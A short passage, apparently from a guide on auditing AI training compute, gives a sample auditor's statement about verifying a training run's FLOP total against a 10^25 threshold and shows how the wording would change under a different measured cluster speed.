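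> We confirmed that the ledger holds one million hashes, unaltered since the developer posted them. The starting weights match the published seed, and the released model matches the last hash. We replayed 300 random steps, and every result matched. We infer, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of the steps are correct, so the recorded training took at least 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. We timed the cluster at 40% of its rated speed. At that speed, the run would have left 950,000 chip-hours unused, enough for another 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Our replay could not have detected additional training, so we cannot confirm that the total was below 10^25 FLOP. We took the developer's word that the run took place on these chips, that failures and idle time account for the remaining hours, and that nobody trained the model on other chips or outside the 30 days.

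If the timing test had given 35%, and results from similar clusters made that believable, the auditor could replace everything in the second paragraph after its first sentence:

> We timed the cluster at 35% of its rated speed, which is typical of similar clusters. At that speed, the run would have left about 57,000 chip-hours unused, enough for less than 10^23 FLOP at the declared precision. We infer that training on these chips during the 30 days stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

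The first and third paragraphs would stay almost the same. The developer would have far fewer hours to explain, but the auditor would still have to trust the developer about where the run took place and whether the developer had other chips.
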